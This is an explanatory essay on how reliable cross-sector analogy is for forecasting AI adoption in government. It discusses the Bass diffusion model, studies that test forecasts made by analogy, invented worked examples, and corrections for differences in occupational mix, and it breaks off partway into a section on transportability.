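# How reliable is cross-sector analogy for forecasting AI adoption in government?

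## How forecasts carry over from business to government

In cross-sector analogy, a forecaster takes a technology's observed path in one sector and predicts a similar path in another. The first is called the source sector and the second the target sector. In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) in public administration, the source is usually technology firms, banks or business at large. The target is government, which often includes state schools, hospitals and the police as well as ministries and agencies. Forecasters typically predict that government will do what business has done, some years later.

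In the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a committee grouped analogy with trend extrapolation among the methods that rely on historical data. It warned that extrapolation gets harder when the forces behind the historical record change. An analogy across sectors requires those forces to hold both over time and between business and government.

### Who makes these forecasts, and why by analogy

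Consultancies and market research firms publish such forecasts, often for technology vendors. Finance ministries use them in spending plans, think tanks in reform proposals, and AI policy researchers in arguments about what governments will be able to do. For example, the trade outlet CIO Africa published predictions for government AI in 2026 that drew on a report by the research firm IDC, commissioned by the software company SAS. IDC found that agencies already use generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request) at least as much as other industries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a delay, but SAS sells to agencies and so has an interest in the finding.

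Government budgets and jobs depend on accurate forecasts of AI adoption. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that work on a US federal budget begins a year and a half before the fiscal year. Agencies therefore have to forecast what AI will be able to do, whether or not such forecasts are possible. The Trump administration also tied AI deployment to cuts in the federal workforce. If the jobs are cut first and the savings come late or never, agencies will be short of staff. *The AI Adoption Gap* raises the further concern that a government far behind on AI will be unable to oversee the companies that build it.

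Forecasters use analogy because a new technology has no history in the target sector from which to extend a trend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a similar problem in archaeology, which is how to explain odd marks on the necks of Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes. Potters in Peru today use such marks to tell their pots apart in a shared kiln, and analogy with this practice may be the only way to explain the ancient marks. Unlike the archaeologists, people who forecast government technology can later check their forecasts against what happens.

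Comparable cases also correct optimism. The textbook section *Forecasting by analogy* retells a story from Kahneman and Lovallo about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to need 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert in curriculum design, then considered similar projects elsewhere, of which 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. The more accurate forecast came from a reference class, a set of past cases whose spread of outcomes serves as the starting forecast for a new one. Many forecasts about AI in government rely on only one case, business.

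### The steps of the inference

In an argument from analogy, the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Applied to a technology, the argument has five steps, each with its own assumption.

In an invented example, most large insurers have a chatbot that takes in new claims by 2026. At a typical insurer, 60% of claims arrive through the chatbot, that share has stopped rising, and the claims department has 20% fewer staff than before. A finance ministry official concludes that the national benefits agency will follow in three years.

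The official begins by observing the source sector, and assumes that the insurers' figures measure what the forecast is about. That is hard to ensure, because surveys measure adoption in different ways. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. All three figures can be correct, mainly because large firms employ more people and are more likely to adopt AI. In finance, the figures were 30% of firms and 63% of workers. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives a newer figure for finance and insurance firms, 33.9% in May 2026. The wording of survey questions also affects the results. When the Census Bureau widened its question in November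 2025 from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, reported adoption in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling.

Insurers and benefits agencies both take applications from the public, check evidence against written rules, and pay or refuse. The official assumes that these similarities led insurers to adopt chatbots. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might bear life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real, but adding more would have helped little because nothing tied them to life. Insurers may have bought chatbots because customers tired of waiting on the phone can move to a rival. If that was the reason, the similar paperwork is irrelevant to whether benefits agencies will adopt them, since claimants can't go elsewhere.

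The official must also choose whether to carry over only the fact that chatbots spread, or also the speed, the 60% share and the 20% saving. Either way, the official assumes that whatever carries over is a property of the technology and would appear wherever the technology was adopted.

Most forecasters then adjust for the differences between government and business. The official adds three years for procurement, data protection checks and old computer systems. These are institutional barriers, meaning rules, incentives or structures of government that delay, slow or cap adoption, or reduce its effect. Adding years works only if the barriers just delay adoption. If the law gives every claimant the right to speak to a person, the agency will not reach the insurers' 60%, however many years the official adds.

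Last, the official forecasts that by 2029 the agency will have a claims chatbot in service, which will eventually take 60% of new claims and let the agency manage with 20% fewer claims staff. The official assumes that the 2029 chatbot will be much the same product as the 2026 one. That is doubtful with AI, and Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches scale.

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a stricter procedure. Experts listed as many analogies as they could, rated how similar each was to the target, and matched each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of the target. An administrator then used a fixed rule to derive the forecast. In eight conflict situations, unaided experts predicted the decisions correctly 32% of the time, little better than chance, and structured analogies raised this to 46%. Among experts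 who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy was 60%. The study covered conflicts rather than the spread of technologies, so its results support the use of a structured procedure more than any forecast about chatbots. The official, who had one source and no rule, is closer to the unaided experts.

### Four layers of adoption

The word "adoption" covers several things. Individual use means that workers use a tool in their job, whether or not the employer has provided it, as when a caseworker pastes a letter into ChatGPT. Organisational adoption means that the employer has formally bought, approved or deployed the tool, for example through a licence for the whole agency. Process integration means that the employer has redesigned the work so that a service or procedure depends on the tool, as when claims reach caseworkers only after a chatbot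 has sorted them. An effect is a measured change in cost, output, quality or staffing that the tool causes, such as a fall in waiting times compared with offices without the chatbot.

In government, the first two layers, individual use and organisational adoption, differ widely. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. In the EU countries, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The figures were 55% and 36% in the UK, and 70% and 32% in the US. The respondents came from an online panel and probably like digital tools more than their colleagues do, which would inflate individual use more than organisational adoption. However, the 46-point gap in the EU countries is large enough that some of it would remain even after a substantial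 correction for this bias.

The layers also do not always arrive in order. The Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23%. Some firms had worker use without formal adoption, and others had formal adoption without worker use. Among adopters, 57% used AI in three or fewer functions.

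Formal adoption is also an early stage in an organisation's use of AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) followed organisations with a company-wide ChatGPT account. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for them grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among firms that had already adopted by the start of that period, so a count of adopters would have missed much of the change. Greater use also doesn't mean that AI has been integrated into work processes. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), which draws on research by Tangi and colleagues, government benefits from AI only when structure, governance and culture change as well.

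Even in business, AI's effects are rarer than its use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. AI was in active use at 69% of the firms, yet nine in ten executives reported no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. A forecaster who applies those numbers to government is basing one forecast on another, because nobody has yet observed the predicted changes in business.

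The public sector workers surveyed by Esnaashari and colleagues were more positive, and about 80% of users said that generative AI made them more productive. This was their opinion, and no one measured their output. Higher productivity also need not reduce staffing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that only 2% of firms reported a fall in employment because of AI. These falls were correlated with using AI across many business functions and with investment in operations. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant association with them after controlling for those two factors. These are only correlations, but they give reason to doubt forecasts that infer a smaller government payroll from the share of officials who use ChatGPT.

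### The S-shaped curve

Most forecasts of adoption, at any layer, assume an S-shaped diffusion curve. A diffusion curve plots the share of possible adopters that have adopted against time, and it usually has this shape because few adopt at first, then the pace picks up, peaks around the halfway point and slows as the share nears its final level. The economist Griliches (1960) found this pattern almost everywhere in the spread of hybrid seed corn across the United States, and again in farm machines such as combines. Medieval monasteries spread in a similar way. According to a National Academies history of diffusion, the Cistercian monks founded about 80% of their roughly 740 monasteries in the order's first century, and nearly half in the thirty years after 1125.

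Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* compares the two main explanations of how adoption spreads. In the epidemic model, adoption is held back by a lack of information, and information spreads from users to non-users much as an infection does. (The Bass model, a formula that forecasters often use, includes a term for this kind of imitation.) In the probit model, possible adopters differ in their expected gains and costs, and each adopts when the technology becomes worthwhile for it. A government agency can learn from the insurers and catch up quickly if information is the obstacle, but the insurers' success changes little for the agency if the obstacle is its own costs and gains.

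Adoption curves with the same shape can differ in every number that a forecaster needs. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) described the differences between farming areas with three quantities: the origin (when adoption began), the slope (how fast it rose) and the ceiling (the level at which it stopped rising). All three varied between areas, even for one crop in one country. Some areas started late because nobody had yet bred a hybrid that suited them, or because seed producers had not yet entered the market there. A late start, in farming or in government, therefore does not prove that adopters were reluctant.

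### Four kinds of prediction

A forecast can predict the direction of adoption (whether it will rise), its timing (when it will reach a given point), its ceiling (the highest level it will reach) or its effect. The first three can each apply to individual use, organisational adoption or process integration, so a clear forecast also specifies which of these layers it covers. The official's forecast for the benefits agency contains all four kinds of prediction, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are right.

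| Kind of prediction | Forecast made in 2026 | Invented outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The agency moves claims to a chatbot | It does | Right |
| Timing | In service by 2029 | In service in early 2029 | Right |
| Ceiling | 60% of new claims | The share levels off at 35% | Wrong |
| Effect | 20% fewer claims staff | No change, as staff move to the backlog of appeals | Wrong |

The consultant who suggested the idea can say that the agency followed the insurers on schedule, but the official who cut the staffing budget is short of money because the chatbot saved less than forecast. The chatbot could as easily have arrived five years late and then saved the agency exactly as much as it saved the insurers.

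The statement "government is three years behind" is meaningful only for a given level of adoption, because the lag is the time between the source sector and the target sector reaching the same level. In the table, the agency is three years behind at launch, but it never reaches 60%, so there is no lag to measure at that level.

### What would make the method reliable

The National Research Council committee called a forecast successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. It added that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. One good forecast is therefore weak evidence for a method, which has to be judged by its record over many forecasts.

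Cross-sector analogy is reliable for a given kind of prediction if forecasts of that kind have regularly been more accurate than a simple baseline that ignores the source sector. The forecasters must have specified the layer and the date in advance, and the record must include technologies that failed to spread. For direction, the baseline is that use will rise, which is right so often that matching it is not evidence of reliability. For timing and the ceiling, the baseline is that government's own recent trend will continue or, where there is no trend, that the technology will follow the usual course of earlier technologies in government. For effect, the baseline is no measurable change. The errors must also be small enough for the decision at hand. For example, an agency that fixes its budget eighteen months ahead cannot use a predicted date that could be off by five years.

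## Transferring an adoption curve, and how accurate that has been

To carry an adoption curve from business to government, a forecaster needs a formula with a few numbers that can differ between the two. The usual choice is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass set out in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass found that it reproduced the size and timing of the sales peak well in the past sales of eleven consumer products. Borrowing a curve before the target sector has adopted anything is harder, and later researchers have measured how much harder.

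### The Bass model

In the Bass model, people or organisations adopt for two reasons. Some decide independently, for instance after reading about a product, and others follow those who already have it. Let F stand for the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. The model is then a single differential equation:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here dF/dt is the speed at which F rises, normally per year, 1 − F is the share of eventual adopters who have yet to adopt, and p + qF is the rate at which they do so. In that rate, p measures independent adoption, which stays constant, and q measures imitation, whose effect grows with F. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, the remaining adopters come in at a rate of 3% a year at the start, when there is nobody to imitate. Once half have adopted, the rate is 22% a year (0.03 plus half of 0.38).

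The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* solves the equation for a product that starts with no users:

F(t) = p(e^((p+q)t) − 1) / (p e^((p+q)t) + q)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Multiplying F(t) by m, the final number of adopters, gives the number who have adopted by time t. New adoptions per year peak at time t*:

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the peak comes after 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted. The formula applies only if q is larger than p. If p is larger, adoption is fastest at launch and slows from then on, a pattern that Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, illustrate with blockbuster films.

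Lilien and colleagues also list the model's simplifying assumptions, several of which fit government poorly. For example, the model assumes that earlier adopters can only encourage later ones, but a city whose chatbot gives residents wrong legal advice may discourage other cities. It also treats adoption as yes or no, so organisational adoption and process integration each need a separate curve.

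### The ceiling has to come from the target

An analogy can supply p and q, because both are rates and do not depend on how many adopters there are. But the final number of adopters, m, depends on how many agencies exist, what the law lets them automate and what their clients will accept, and business experience provides little information about any of these. Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating m separately, for example from a survey of long-term purchase intentions, even for a product that already has some sales. The official in the invented example carried over the insurers' 60% share of claims as well as their speed, although an analogy is a poorer source for the final share than for the speed.

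A second invented case shows how much each number matters. Suppose a tool spreads through business with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and every firm eventually adopts it. A forecaster then makes three cumulative changes for government.

| Assumptions | Adopted by year 5 | Adopted by year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Business curve (p = 0.03, q = 0.38, ceiling 100%) | 33% | 81% |
| Weaker imitation (q = 0.25) | 25% | 62% |
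| As above, with a ceiling of 70% | 17% | 44% |
| As above, with a start two years later | 9% | 33% |

No single change looks extreme, but together they cut the year-five forecast by almost three quarters. The lag also grows with adoption, from three years at 9% to five years at 33% and nine years at 60%.

Early data from government would not show which changes were right. A forecast that kept the business curve intact but started it three years late would also predict about 9% in year five, as the last row of the table does. By year ten, it would predict 55%, compared with 33% in that row.

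### A test on consumer electronics

For a long time the evidence for borrowing p and q was thin. In one well-known case, Bass and colleagues wanted to forecast US satellite television subscriptions for 1994 to 1999, so they asked managers whether the pattern would look more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. The managers chose cable, and the results were promising, but they could be checked against only five observations.

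Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, ran a much larger test using American sales records for 97 electronic products. Products launched before 1995 could serve as analogies, using only their sales up to 1995, and later products were the targets. The researchers dropped products with fewer than five years of sales, those whose early years were missing and those that no sensible Bass curve would fit. That left 23 analogies, including the fax machine and the video recorder, and 21 targets, including smartphones and DVD players. They checked the forecasts against 210 annual sales figures for the targets.

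Their error measure is the average gap between forecast and actual annual sales over the product's life, divided by the product's mean annual sales. A gap counts the same whether the forecast is too high or too low. If a product sells a million units in an average year and the forecasts miss by 500,000 on average, the error is 50%. The more common percentage error divides each gap by that year's sales, which gives absurdly large errors for new products in the first year or two, when hardly anyone is buying.

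| Source of p and q | Mean error |
|---|---|
| The target product's own sales | 13.7% |
| The best single analogy, picked in hindsight | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 analogies | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53.4% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 53.8% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59.4% |
| The single most similar analogy | 64.9% |
| A single analogy picked at random | 69.3% |
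| Averages from two published tables | 69.0% and 103.1% |

The first two rows show accuracy limits that no real forecast could reach. A curve fitted to the product's own sales had an error of 13.7%, partly because the Bass model describes first purchases while the records also counted replacements. Copying the old product that turned out to be the best match gave an error of 30.1%. Realistic methods using several analogies had errors between 53% and 59%.

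An error in annual sales is hard to translate into a lag in years, but the invented business curve above gives a rough conversion. If a forecaster got the curve's shape and ceiling exactly right but started it three years late, the error on this measure over the first ten years would be 46%. Starting it four years late would raise the error to 57%. The typical error from several analogies is therefore about as large as the error from being three to four years out, while the official's whole adjustment for the benefits agency was three years.

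### Why similarity hardly helped

Forecasts based on the single most similar product were only slightly more accurate than those based on a product drawn at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. Goodwin and colleagues had measured similarity on 13 equally weighted characteristics, such as portability, launch date and the number of days an average earner would have to work to buy the product. In their regressions, only a few of these predicted p and q, including price in days of work and whether the product's main use was entertainment. The irrelevant characteristics may have cancelled out the useful ones, much as in Reid's argument about inhabited planets.

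Product categories were also a weak guide. The researchers compared groups as different as farm equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics in a separate set of 54 products. After adjusting for launch date, market size and length of record, they found no significant difference in p or q between the groups. Products varied about as much within a group as between groups. By the same logic, "financial services" may be too broad a source for a forecast about benefits agencies, even if both process claims.

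Averaging helped more than careful selection did. For DVD players, a forecast based on the single most similar product had an error of 113%, while one that averaged the five most similar had an error of 15.7%. That is an extreme case, but the general pattern held. Most of the gain came from the first five or six analogies, even when the researchers picked them at random.

Averaging several old products helps largely because their individual peculiarities tend to cancel out. If the peculiarities are independent, averaging five cases removes 80% of the variance they cause, and going from five to 23 removes only another 16% of the original variance. Averaging does not remove errors that all the cases share. A forecaster who averages separate curves for banks, retailers, insurers and telecoms firms, instead of using a single curve for "business", will remove some noise. But firms in all four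 sectors compete for customers, so the average will still include the effect of competition on adoption.

### Old curves and a borrowed ceiling

The electronics forecasts shared an error because q, the strength of imitation, was higher for products launched after 1995 than for older ones. Goodwin and colleagues estimated the rise at 0.485, after allowing for the length of each sales record. Typical values for the older products were below 0.5. They suggest that the internet strengthened word of mouth, but cite other researchers who point to the rapid fall in prices of high-technology goods. No forecaster could have known about the change in 1995. One of the methods, regression, underestimated q by 0.26 on average. In the invented business curve, an error of that size would mean forecasting 33% adoption by year five when the true figure was 55%.

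Forecasts of government AI adoption that take their q from the spread of desktop computers or websites through government could predict far too slow a spread if imitation has sped up again. A more recent source, such as businesses' adoption of AI, could reduce this problem, but its curve is incomplete. When a record stops before adoption has peaked, the usual fitting method tends to put p too low and q too high. Only 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, so estimates based on business adoption may have these errors.

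Real forecasts would probably have been worse than the table suggests, because the researchers used hindsight to set the ceiling, m. They fitted a Bass curve to each target's actual sales and gave the resulting m to every method. The comparison between methods is still fair, but a real forecaster would have to estimate m. If the true ceiling is 70% and the forecaster assumes 100%, every forecast of the number of adopters will be 43% too high, even with perfect values for p and q. In a later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) treat the ceiling, its timing and the choice of analogies as separate tasks, and argue that no single method is likely to handle all of them well.

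The test also favored analogy because it left out products that had vanished within a few years. Lilien and colleagues call this a success bias. Published curves come almost entirely from innovations that spread, so a forecast built on them assumes success. A forecaster looking for curves of AI use among firms will likewise find few for tools that firms tried and dropped.

The researchers also did not include a baseline that ignored other products. Their results show that forecasts based on several analogies are more accurate than those based on one, but not whether analogy is more accurate than a simple rule of thumb. This matters for forecasts of timing, where analogy counts as reliable only if it improves on a forecast from government's own past trend.

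### One analogy or several

Forecasters can also use analogies without a curve, by asking experts how similar cases turned out. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied only on the British port of Milford Haven, which it considered the most comparable site. Green and Armstrong retell the story as a warning. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. The official's comparison with insurers has a similar weakness, because their chatbots are only a few years old.

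Structured analogies raised average forecasting accuracy from 32% to 46% across eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The method improved accuracy in seven of the eight, but its accuracy ranged from 8% for the takeover to 92% for the dam, so the average is a poor guide to any one case.

Part of the improvement came from a fixed rule, which used the outcome of whichever analogy the expert had rated most similar as the forecast. When the experts made their own forecasts after the same exercise, they were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where they went against their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Experts with five or more years of experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, though direct experience of the analogous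 case did seem to matter.

Experts who could think of at least two analogies reached 56% accuracy, against 38% for those with only one. Experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one reached 60%, but that figure comes from just 23 forecasts. Accuracy fell to about 40% when Green and Armstrong combined all of each expert's analogies instead of using only the closest, whereas with electronics, using more analogies improved the forecast.

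The two studies forecast different things, which may explain why their results differ. Values of q are numbers, so averaging one that is too high with one that is too low can give a result near the truth. The possible outcomes of a strike or a takeover are distinct and can't be averaged, so weaker analogies may outvote the best one. Experts who can recall several cases may also know more about the subject, in which case the number of analogies is a sign of a good forecaster but does little to improve the forecast. In research on government policy, the Manchester doctoral thesis *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (2011) found that structured analogies improved on unaided judgement, but that the number of analogies an expert recalled did not seem to affect accuracy.

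The conflict study is most relevant to forecasting the direction of government AI adoption. Its experts chose from three to six possible outcomes, none of which specified a date. A similar exercise might help predict whether a benefits agency will introduce a chatbot, abandon it or never try one. The study provides no evidence about how fast the chatbot would spread or where its use would level off.

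### Early data from the target itself

The most favourable results for analogy come from forecasts that begin after launch. To predict how many people would try a new product in its first year, Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, calculated what share of first-year triers each of 12 national launches, mainly of groceries, had gained by a given week. By week 13 the average was 31%. Dividing a new product's week-13 figure by 0.31, or roughly tripling it, therefore gives a forecast of its year-end total.

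They then tried this on 34 new drugs, counting the doctors who had prescribed each one at least once. Over the remaining weeks of the year, the average error was 12% with analogies and 20% with the best standard model. For the year-end total, which is usually what a planner needs, analogies helped little, with an error of 26% against 28% for the standard model. A straight line drawn through the early data did much worse, at 41%.

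Every one of these forecasts used data from the drug's own first 13 weeks, so none relied on analogy alone. The borrowed pattern became useful only once the drug had a short record of its own. Across the original 12 launches, the average error in the year-end forecast was 84% with four weeks of data, 57% with eight, 13% with thirteen and 6% with twenty-six.

The adoption pattern also changed with the setting. Wright and Stern had data on 19 grocery products in controlled test markets, small American cities where the companies managed marketing closely and got products into shops immediately. Of the people who tried these products in the first year, 60% had done so by week 13, about twice the share in national launches. A manager who applied the test-market figure to a typical national launch would have forecast only about half of the actual first-year triers. Forecasters take the same risk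 when they use a well-funded pilot, or a technology firm with few old systems, to predict adoption across a whole government.

A government forecaster can start with parameter values from elsewhere and give the target's own data more weight as they accumulate. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) proposed a formal version of this in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*. They pooled 213 applications of diffusion models from 15 articles, related the parameters to the type of innovation and the country, and used Bayesian statistics to merge the pooled results with new data. For AI tools that agencies have used for a year or two, this is a better starting point than transferring a business adoption curve unchanged.

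### From one country to another

Transferring an adoption curve between countries is more like transferring one from business to government than the electronics test is, because both keep the technology and change the adopters. The electronics test changed the product within the same national market. *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns* (Gatignon, Eliashberg and Robertson, 1989) studied six household products, from dishwashers to pocket calculators, in 14 European countries between 1965 and 1980.

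Colour television spread at very different speeds in Austria and West Germany, two neighbours with a common language. The estimates were p = 0.05 and q = 0.47 for Austria, and p = 0.03 and q = 0.19 for West Germany. These values imply that new adoptions peaked after about four years in Austria and eight in West Germany. Some of the difference may be noise, since short records make the estimates unstable. For 24 of the 84 combinations of product and country, the country's own data gave no usable estimates.

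They therefore estimated the ceiling separately and tried to predict p and q from features of each country, including how cosmopolitan its people were (measured by foreign travel, international mail and similar contacts) and how mobile they were (measured by car ownership and use). More cosmopolitan countries had a higher p for all six products. The effect of mobility on q was positive for dishwashers, lawnmowers and car radios, but negative for freezers and colour televisions, so a correction that worked for lawnmowers would have made the forecast for televisions worse. Someone who uses government websites to estimate how much to lower q for government, and then applies the same reduction to AI, could make a similar mistake.

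Other international tests used data that a forecaster would not have in a real transfer. *An analogical approach to the long term forecasting of major new product sales* (1989) reports encouraging forecasts of colour television sales in Western Europe three and five years ahead, but these used the first four or six years of sales in the target country. Goodwin and colleagues describe work in which Ilonen and colleagues predicted mobile phone use in one country from the curves of similar countries over the same years, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time.

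### Analogies in a government setting

The closest thing to a direct test in government is a study of the public's response to two digital schemes in an EU country. One scheme offered students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other offered parents free training in internet safety. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to forecast the results, including what share of students would buy a laptop and how many weeks it would take for half of them to join.

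Twenty experts who used unaided judgement had an average error of 95% across five questions. Another twenty recalled and rated analogies before forecasting, and their error was 87%. They were more accurate than the unaided group on three questions and less accurate on two. The error was 69% for ten experts who revised their forecasts after anonymous feedback, and 43% for five who discussed their analogies face to face. The last result is encouraging, but it comes from a single group whose members all ranked as highly expert, so their expertise may explain part of the lower error.

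Timing was especially hard to predict in the laptop scheme. Half of the students had joined within three and a half weeks, but the unaided experts missed this by seven and a half weeks on average, and those who used analogies by five. Both groups were much closer on the share who would eventually buy a laptop, which was 87%, with average errors of 10 and 12 percentage points. They were less accurate about final uptake in the training scheme, where just over half of eligible parents took the training and both groups missed that figure by more than 20 points.

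The experts were also far too confident. Nikolopoulos and colleagues asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the result. The ranges contained it 38% of the time for unaided experts and 36% for those who used analogies. Using analogies made the forecasts slightly more accurate on average, but did not make the experts better at judging how wrong they might be. For a finance ministry, a range that is too narrow can do as much harm as a central estimate that is too high.

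These were citizens responding to a subsidy or a free course, not agencies changing how they work, and the experts could draw their analogies from anywhere. None of these studies took a curve from business, used it to forecast adoption by government agencies and then scored the forecast, so the typical error of such a transfer is unknown. In the electronics test, the typical error was above 50%, even within a single national market and with the ceiling supplied. Forecasting government adoption from business is easier in one respect, because the technology is the same, but harder in two others, because the adopters differ and the ceiling is unknown. Until someone scores such forecasts, a forecaster has no good grounds for promising a smaller error.

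## Does government really lag behind business in adopting technology?

The official in the invented example added three years to the insurers' schedule, assuming that government adopts technology later than business. The historical record only partly supports that assumption. American government was ahead of business in adopting desktop computers and the early internet, at least by the usual measures. Differences in the jobs people do can also account for much of the apparent gap between the sectors, whichever is ahead.

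### Desktop computers and the early internet

Bretschneider and Wittmer (1993), in *Organizational Adoption of Microcomputer Technology*, compared public and private employers when microcomputers, small machines for individual desks, were the newest office technology. In a large national survey of data processing organisations, public organisations had more microcomputers per employee than private ones, after the researchers controlled for size, experience with computers, current investment in them, procurement practices and the kind of work done.

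There are two possible reasons why computer use might be higher in government than in business. Government work involves a lot of information, so more of its staff have a use for a computer. Public employers also pay less, and may have offered computers as a perk to make up for it. The difference matters for forecasting because information-heavy work would favour almost any office technology, including generative AI, whereas the perk would matter only for equipment that employees like to have. Computers bought as perks would also raise adoption without raising output much.

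Because the study controls for procurement practices, its comparison leaves out any delay caused by slow government purchasing. It is good evidence that public status did not in itself hold microcomputers back, but a typical agency with typical purchasing rules could still have been late. The number of machines per employee also does not show when the machines arrived or what staff did with them.

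The demand for new technology in government often came from the people running programmes. *Computing and Public Organizations* (Kraemer and Dedrick, 1997) reviews research in which programme managers were more interested in new information technology than the managers of computing departments were, because the programme managers wanted more control over their own computing. Federal agencies also had money for information technology, spending $25 billion on it in 1993, about two and a half times as much as in 1983.

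Surveys of workers also put government ahead. In December 1998, about 32% of employees in public administration used the internet at work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Government and financial industry workers use Internet most* (2001). That was the highest rate of any industry group, just above the 30% in finance, insurance and real estate. The bureau's *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) covers all government employees, including teachers in state schools. In October 2003, 69.1% of them used a computer at work, against 53.5% of private-sector employees, and 56.0% used the internet at work, against 39.3%.

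A gap in technology use between government and business need not mean that one lags the other, because the two sectors employ people in different jobs. *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2002) reports that 52.5% of government workers and 35.6% of private-sector employees used the internet at work in September 2001. At the rate it grew over the next two years, private-sector use would not have reached 52.5% until about 2011, but it would be odd to conclude that business follows government after nine years.

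### Correcting for the mix of jobs

In 2003, more than half of government workers had management or professional jobs, compared with 30.9% of private-sector employees. Across all employers, 79.6% of people in such jobs used a computer at work, compared with 42.6% of other workers. The 42.6% figure is calculated from counts in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons who used a computer or the Internet at work*.

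Computer use was 37 points higher among managers and professionals than among everyone else, and their share of the workforce was at least 19 points higher in government. Multiplying these differences gives a rough estimate that the mix of jobs explains at least about 7 points of government's 15.6-point lead. A finer breakdown would change the estimate, because "everyone else" includes both clerical staff, 73.5% of whom used a computer, and construction workers, 18.9% of whom did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed government's 2001 lead to its occupational makeup without qualification, but described that makeup as only part of the reason for the 2003 lead.

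The same correction can shrink an apparent lag. The forecaster takes business's adoption rate for each occupation and applies it to government's mix of occupations:

expected government adoption = Σ (share of government staff in occupation i × business adoption rate in occupation i)

In an invented example, business employs equal numbers of desk and frontline staff, and an AI tool has reached 60% of the desk staff and 20% of the frontline staff. Government employs many more frontline staff, such as nurses and police officers.

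| | Desk staff | Frontline staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business workforce | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of government workforce | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Adoption in business | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Expected adoption in government | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Observed adoption in government | not known | not known | 25% |

Government is 15 points behind business, but 8 of those points come from its mix of jobs. The other 7 may come from institutional barriers or from other differences that the two job categories don't capture.

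The distinction matters for timing because the 8 points are not a delay. Suppose adoption eventually levels off at 90% of desk staff and 30% of frontline staff, and government reaches both rates in the same year as business. Overall adoption will then be 60% in business and 48% in government, because a smaller share of government staff work at desks. A forecaster who reads this 12-point gap as a lag will wrongly expect it to close.

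The remaining 7 points could also reflect different patterns of adoption. Government's 25% could come from rates of 60% among desk staff and 10% among frontline staff, or from 39% and 19%. In the first case, an official forecasting for a benefits agency, where most staff work at desks, should expect no lag. In the second, desk staff are 21 points behind their counterparts in business. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so the official needs government adoption rates by occupation.

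This version of the correction suits individual use. For organisational adoption, the forecaster would reweight by organisation size instead, because large firms adopt AI more often than small ones. A country with a few big ministries and thousands of small councils could look advanced or backward depending on whether the survey counts organisations or employees.

### When the correction is valid

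The calculation assumes that, without institutional barriers, a desk worker in government would be as likely to use the tool as a desk worker in business. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formal account of when such an assumption is justified. They call the problem transportability, and they mainly study whether an experiment in one population can be used to infer the effect of a treatment in another.

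In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

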